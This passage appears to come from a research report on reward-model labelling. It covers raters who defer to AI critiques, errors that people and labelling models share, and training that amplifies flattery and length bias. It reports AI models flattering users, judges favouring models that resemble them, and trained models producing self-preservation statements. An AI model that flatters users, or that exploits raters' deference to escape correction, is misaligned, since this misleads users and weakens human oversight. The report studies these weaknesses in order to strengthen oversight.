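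McAleese and colleagues found that critics can catch bugs in code that a classifier misses. They trained a classifier to detect inserted bugs and looked at the tenth of cases where it was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the bug in about 54% of those cases. Since each method can detect faults that the other misses, a reward model that is given both the response and a critique has an advantage over one that is given only one of them.

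A fluent critique can still lead to a wrong score. One argument in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, the first of which is that someone believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it was that this premise already contains a moral claim, which is wrong because the premise only describes what someone believes. Three specialists gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 analysed it point by point and gave it 0.9.

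More reasoning did not reliably help models judge these critiques. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, on a measure where random scores get 0.173. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that it does not carry over to judging critiques. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

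### Trials with assisted raters

The most detailed trials of AI assistance for raters come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Nine groups of raters saw different versions of this output, and a tenth worked without it. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

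Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the assistant had judged correctly. They were right on 64.0% of those it had misjudged, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. Only this kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

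All the raters could search the web themselves, so some of the benefit probably came from saving them time. Jain and colleagues also tested a simple debate, in which the assistant argued for both verdicts. Raters no longer followed its wrong answers, but their accuracy did not improve. They had at least twice as much to read as with any other kind of help and may have ignored much of it.

The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with confidence levels made raters significantly less accurate than they were working alone. Testing an assistant only on new raters would have missed this change.

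*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, with tasks closer to the oversight of AI systems. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification, or worked through smaller questions that Gemini had prepared and mostly answered in advance. With both kinds of help, raters had to assess a model's reasoning, though neither kind is quite a critique.

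The researchers combined three raters' answers to each question by plurality vote. The table separates the questions by whether the same model answered correctly on its own.

| Raters' accuracy | Working alone | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

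With Sonnet's help, raters' overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of all questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with it. Raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right, which offset most of this loss.

Shi and colleagues did not treat the groups as a randomised experiment, so differences between the raters could explain part of the change. The assistants' help was also sometimes worse than the answers the models gave alone, because on two of the datasets only the models answering alone could search the web. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help.

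### When raters follow the suggestion

A rater who follows the model adds little to the model's own label. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the risk that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of involving people.

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect this. If a model is right with probability a, and its help raises raters' accuracy by g when it is right and lowers it by l when it is wrong, the average changes by

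ag − (1 − a)l.

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. Raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on those questions (g) and fell by 16.1 points on the rest (l), so their average accuracy fell by about 0.8 points. If a model were right 90% of the time and raters deferred to the same extent, their average accuracy would rise by about 5 points, although they would correct no larger a share of its mistakes. Deference therefore looks more beneficial as models improve, even though it makes the human labels a weaker check on them.

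When raters adopt the model's choices, an anchor set also understates the model's bias. In the earlier example, a model favoured system A by 7 points. If raters switched to its choice in half of all disagreements, the measured bias would be only 3.5 points. The estimate would also look more precise, because the labels would differ less often.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what affects people's willingness to correct a suggestion. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked them to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. They told the workers that an AI had produced the figures, but the researchers had chosen them so that they could control the errors.

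The researchers randomly varied three things. Some workers had to correct any figure they marked as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

The extra work of supplying the right figure made workers accept more of the wrong suggestions but also reject fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for other factors. A developer who mainly wants people to catch the model's errors should still avoid this requirement.

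Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions. Fewer than half the workers had taken that survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this doesn't establish that attitudes caused the difference.

The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the written rules about which figures counted to spot. Raters who judge AI responses by a developer's guidelines face a similar task, and a model is most likely to need correction in applying those guidelines.

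However, Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. Some workers may have missed the rule-based errors because the rules were hard, and might have made the same mistakes without seeing an AI's answer. The experiment shows how often people let errors through when reviewing suggestions, but not how many of those errors the suggestions caused.

### Keeping an independent human label

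Several obvious remedies failed in these trials. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the assistant's information could be misleading, but raters still relied on it too much. Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and put its suggested answers in random order. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus, which did not help, but it was small and most workers had no realistic chance of winning it.

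Showing evidence without a verdict has better support, but only from the earlier rounds of the DeepMind trials. It is also hard to apply to critiques, because saying that a response has a fault is already a partial verdict. A critic could instead point to a line of code and suggest an input to try. The rater would then see the result without having to trust the critic's conclusion, although someone would still have to check that the test is fair.

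Another remedy is to have raters choose before they see the critique and then let them revise their choice. Jain and colleagues cite research on other AI-assisted decisions in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Shi and colleagues list the idea among those that still need testing for oversight, and neither study tried it. The first label is independent of the critique because raters give it before they see the critique. But the revised label may not be better, and raters may take less care over the first one if they know that help is coming.

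Developers should store the labels a rater gives before and after seeing a critique. The first can go into an anchor set, and comparing the two shows how often critiques change raters' choices. To test whether the changes are improvements, a developer can include some comparisons with known answers and attach a false critique to a random half of them. With 100 false critiques, the standard error of the rate at which raters accept them is at most 5 percentage points.

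A simpler arrangement is to withhold critiques on a random sample of comparisons. If raters label 10,000 pairs and see no critique on 500 of them, the other 95% of labels still get any benefit from the critiques, and the developer has 500 labels that the critic did not influence. Raters should not know in advance which pairs will lack critiques, and the sampling has to continue throughout the project, since the DeepMind raters improved enough with practice to change whether the help was useful.

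## Errors that people and models share

Human labels collected independently of a model expose the model's mistakes only where people don't make the same ones. If raters and the labelling model both prefer long answers, they can work separately and still give the same wrong label.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter response. In 200 of them, the shorter response is better under the developer's guidelines because the longer one only adds padding, but the rater and the labelling model both choose the longer one. In the other 800, the longer response is better half the time. The rater is right on 80% of these and the model on 90%, and their errors are independent. The developer then drops every pair where the two labels differ.

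| | Original human labels | After dropping disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 792 |
| Correct labels | 640 (64%) | 576 (73%) |
| Scattered mistakes | 160 | 16 |
| Shared errors | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement between rater and model | 79% | 100% |
| Mistakes that favour the longer response | 78% | 96% |

Filtering removes 90% of the scattered mistakes, but the shared errors then make up 25% of the dataset instead of 20% and become easier to learn. A reward model that judged the 800 pairs correctly and always chose the longer response in the other 200 would match 84% of the original labels and 98% of the filtered ones. One that judged all 1,000 pairs correctly would match only 64% and 73%. Training therefore favours the biased model in both cases, and filtering widens the gap in matched labels from 20 points to 25. If the developer instead sent the 208 disputed pairs to a specialist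 who made no mistakes, 78% of the labels would be correct, but the 200 shared errors would remain.

If the developer actually wanted the longer response in those 200 pairs, perhaps because the extra explanation helps beginners, the raters and the model would still produce the same labels. As with a bias in human labels alone, even a million more labels would not show whether these choices are errors or a true preference.

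### Length and flattery in existing labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for labels in Anthropic-HH that wrongly favoured longer responses. An influence function estimates how a reward model's loss on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more. The trusted set contained comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short, so a training label that raised the loss was probably making the reward model favour length. People re-examined the 100 labels with the most harmful influence and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. They judged 13 of 100 randomly drawn labels wrong.

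The 47% figure comes from the labels the method had picked out as the worst, so it doesn't show how common length bias is. The 13% is closer to an overall error rate, but it includes ordinary slips.

In the main test for flattery, Min and colleagues reversed about 4% of the labels to favour the more flattering response, then ranked all the labels by influence. A reversed label ranked as more harmful than an unaltered one 71% of the time, compared with 80% in a similar test for length and 50% for random ranking. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found fewer of the reversed labels at the same rate of false alarms. This may be because these models also favour long and flattering answers, though the study didn't test this.

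*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favoured the corrections on the rest. Such reward models often learn from both human and model labels, so the result doesn't show which source the preference for agreement came from.

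### Where the overlap comes from

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might reward agreement with a false belief. Agreement can seem supportive even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or the rater may share the user's belief. They conjecture that the problem of shared beliefs is most serious when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as on Arena, but they haven't tested this.

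Labelling models are influenced by earlier preference data, so when a model chooses the longer answer, it may partly be reproducing the choices of earlier raters, even if it had no access to the current raters' labels.

Asking several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI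 Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, using 130 models and a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports newer results for preference comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right response in 91–93% of 400 test pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. At error rates near 8%, that means when one is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. By the first section's formula for clustered samples, the three are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Kohli used the same formula and found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

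Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake, and as models improve, bad keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors. This could partly explain why overlap rises with accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the effect of bad keys by reversing up to 10% of the reference labels, which raised the correlation among ten weaker judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, and a few bad keys would matter much more for judges that are wrong on 8%.

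Overlapping errors also limit how much one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more before training (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). The correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the models' difference in accuracy.

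Raters can bring a model's errors into human labels by asking a chatbot for the answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid online studies, reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. The share may be lower for preference labels, since choosing a response takes less effort than writing one. Copied labels in an anchor set hide part of the labelling model's bias, as do labels from raters who defer to its critiques.

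### How training enlarges the error

How far training enlarges a reward model's error depends partly on how common the unwanted trait already is. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that are flattering, and suppose that flattery adds Δ to a response's score but that flattering and other responses otherwise score alike. By the first section's formula, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a flattering response by exp(Δ/β). When Δ/β is small, the share of flattering responses rises by about

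p(1 − p)Δ/β.

This is a special case of a result by Shapira and colleagues that training changes any trait by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. For example, if 20% of responses are flattering before training, and the reward gap Δ and the penalty β are both 0.1, the exact formula raises the share to 40%. Halving the penalty raises it to 65% instead. If a model almost never flatters, p is close to zero, so training has little flattery to amplify.

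The researchers tested the predicted direction by having a reward model pick the best of several candidate responses. Increasing the number of candidates led to more agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less on the other prompts.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing flattery. It penalizes responses that agree with a false belief. To use it, a developer must already know that flattery is a problem and be able to detect such responses reliably.

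Training can amplify an unwanted trait even when the raters choose correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model to link quality with an irrelevant habit, mentioning AI. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and repeatedly mentioned AI, while most of the rest were poor or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best response with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

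When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. To check whether people would choose as GPT-4.1 had, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people on Prolific, who each picked the best and worst responses for 50 prompts. In 36.1% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, compared with 1.3% in which only the rejected one did. The people were probably right to prefer these answers, but a label doesn't record the reason for a preference.

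A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels learned to favour the word "AI". Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time. Training the language model against it raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and picking the response it scored highest out of 16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. In further best-of-16 tests, the same kind of training also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation.

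Combining human and model labels would not have helped. When GPT-4.1 had ranked a response with the habit first and one without it last, Gemini 3 Pro also preferred the one with the habit in 99.8% of cases. The effect appeared even when such pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant cues limited the habit to 59% and 67% of responses, but the quality of the answers improved much less.

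Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the habit deliberately, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. Length is a plausible natural case because thorough answers are often both better and longer. A reward model could therefore learn to favour length even from labels that are all correct.

A stronger penalty limits amplification but also limits improvement. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people working under time pressure. They expect the errors of both to be mostly systematic. When a small model supplied both the example answers and the comparisons, later DPO training improved the larger model little or not at all. The larger model learned to exploit errors in the comparisons when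 the penalty was weak, and couldn't change enough to unlearn mistakes in the example answers when it was strong. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons came from checking its responses against the correct answers.

### Tests that contain the same error

A reward model that has learned the raters' errors scores better than a correct one when tested on new labels from the same raters. In the worked example, the biased model would match 84% of those labels and the correct one 64%, so the developer would keep the biased one.

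A language model used as a judge can have the same problem. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judge. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong.

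Excluding a judge's own answers does not solve this problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often (51% against 41%) when the same questions were multiple-choice.

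Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models chose the right response in 66% of pairs. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%).

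Even a low measured correlation does not prove independence. In another test, the researchers reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs on which judges with a position bias would then be wrong together. The majority verdict was wrong more often, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the ten judges look equivalent to 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4.

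### Checks from outside the labels

A useful check needs evidence that does not depend on the preferences that raters and models share. To test for length bias, a developer can add useless padding to a good answer and see which version the reward model scores higher. The developer knows the right label because they planted the fault. Hahm and colleagues used similar pairs to show that their reward model favoured the word "AI". A language model can write the pairs cheaply, but a person should confirm that the padding is useless. Planted faults can also test for flattery, false facts and broken code, but only for faults that someone has already thought of.

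Expert review can find faults that nobody anticipated, provided the experts also see pairs on which the rater and the model agree. In the worked example, a random sample of 20 from the 1,000 pairs would miss all 200 shared errors only about 1% of the time. Estimating how common the errors are takes more labels, and 200 labels would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Small trusted sets can also serve other purposes, and Min and colleagues could detect planted bias with 50 trusted comparisons, although comparisons from a different dataset worked less well.

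The price of a careful label depends on how much work the developer has to discard. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 of them, which raised the cost to $93 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $69 and scored higher (81% accuracy against 69%), though the sample was too small to establish a difference. Specialists comparing long medical or legal answers would cost far more. They can recognise a dangerous drug combination that ordinary raters miss, but if they also like long answers, they will confirm the error of favouring length.

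Running code avoids this problem because the result does not depend on anyone's taste. Ye and colleagues ran their models' database queries, compared the results with the correct ones, and checked mathematics problems against known answers. These checks showed that DPO was not helping. Most of the work is in writing the tests or answers, and each further check then takes almost no effort. If the tests reward the wrong behaviour, someone can read them and find the mistake, which is much harder with a reward model. But passing a test does not show that code is readable or does what the user wanted. Ye and colleagues had no such test for their third task, following instructions safely, so they used GPT-4o as the judge.

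Real outcomes cover some of what tests leave out. A developer can find out whether a suggested repair fixed the machine or whether a forecast came true. Such evidence can take months to arrive, and bad advice harms users in the meantime. To compare two kinds of answer fairly, the developer also has to assign them to users at random. Popularity is a poor substitute, since people may like flattery and return for more of it. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

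These checks can't determine what the developers want when the facts don't settle it. In the 200 pairs, an expert may prefer the shorter answer and the raters the longer one, even if both judge carefully. The developers then have to choose, ideally after reviewing several such pairs together with the expert's reasons. This takes time from senior staff, who may disagree, and a quick vote could reproduce the raters' preference for longer answers. But if they agree on a rule for when extra explanation justifies a longer answer, it can settle all 200 labels and many later ones.
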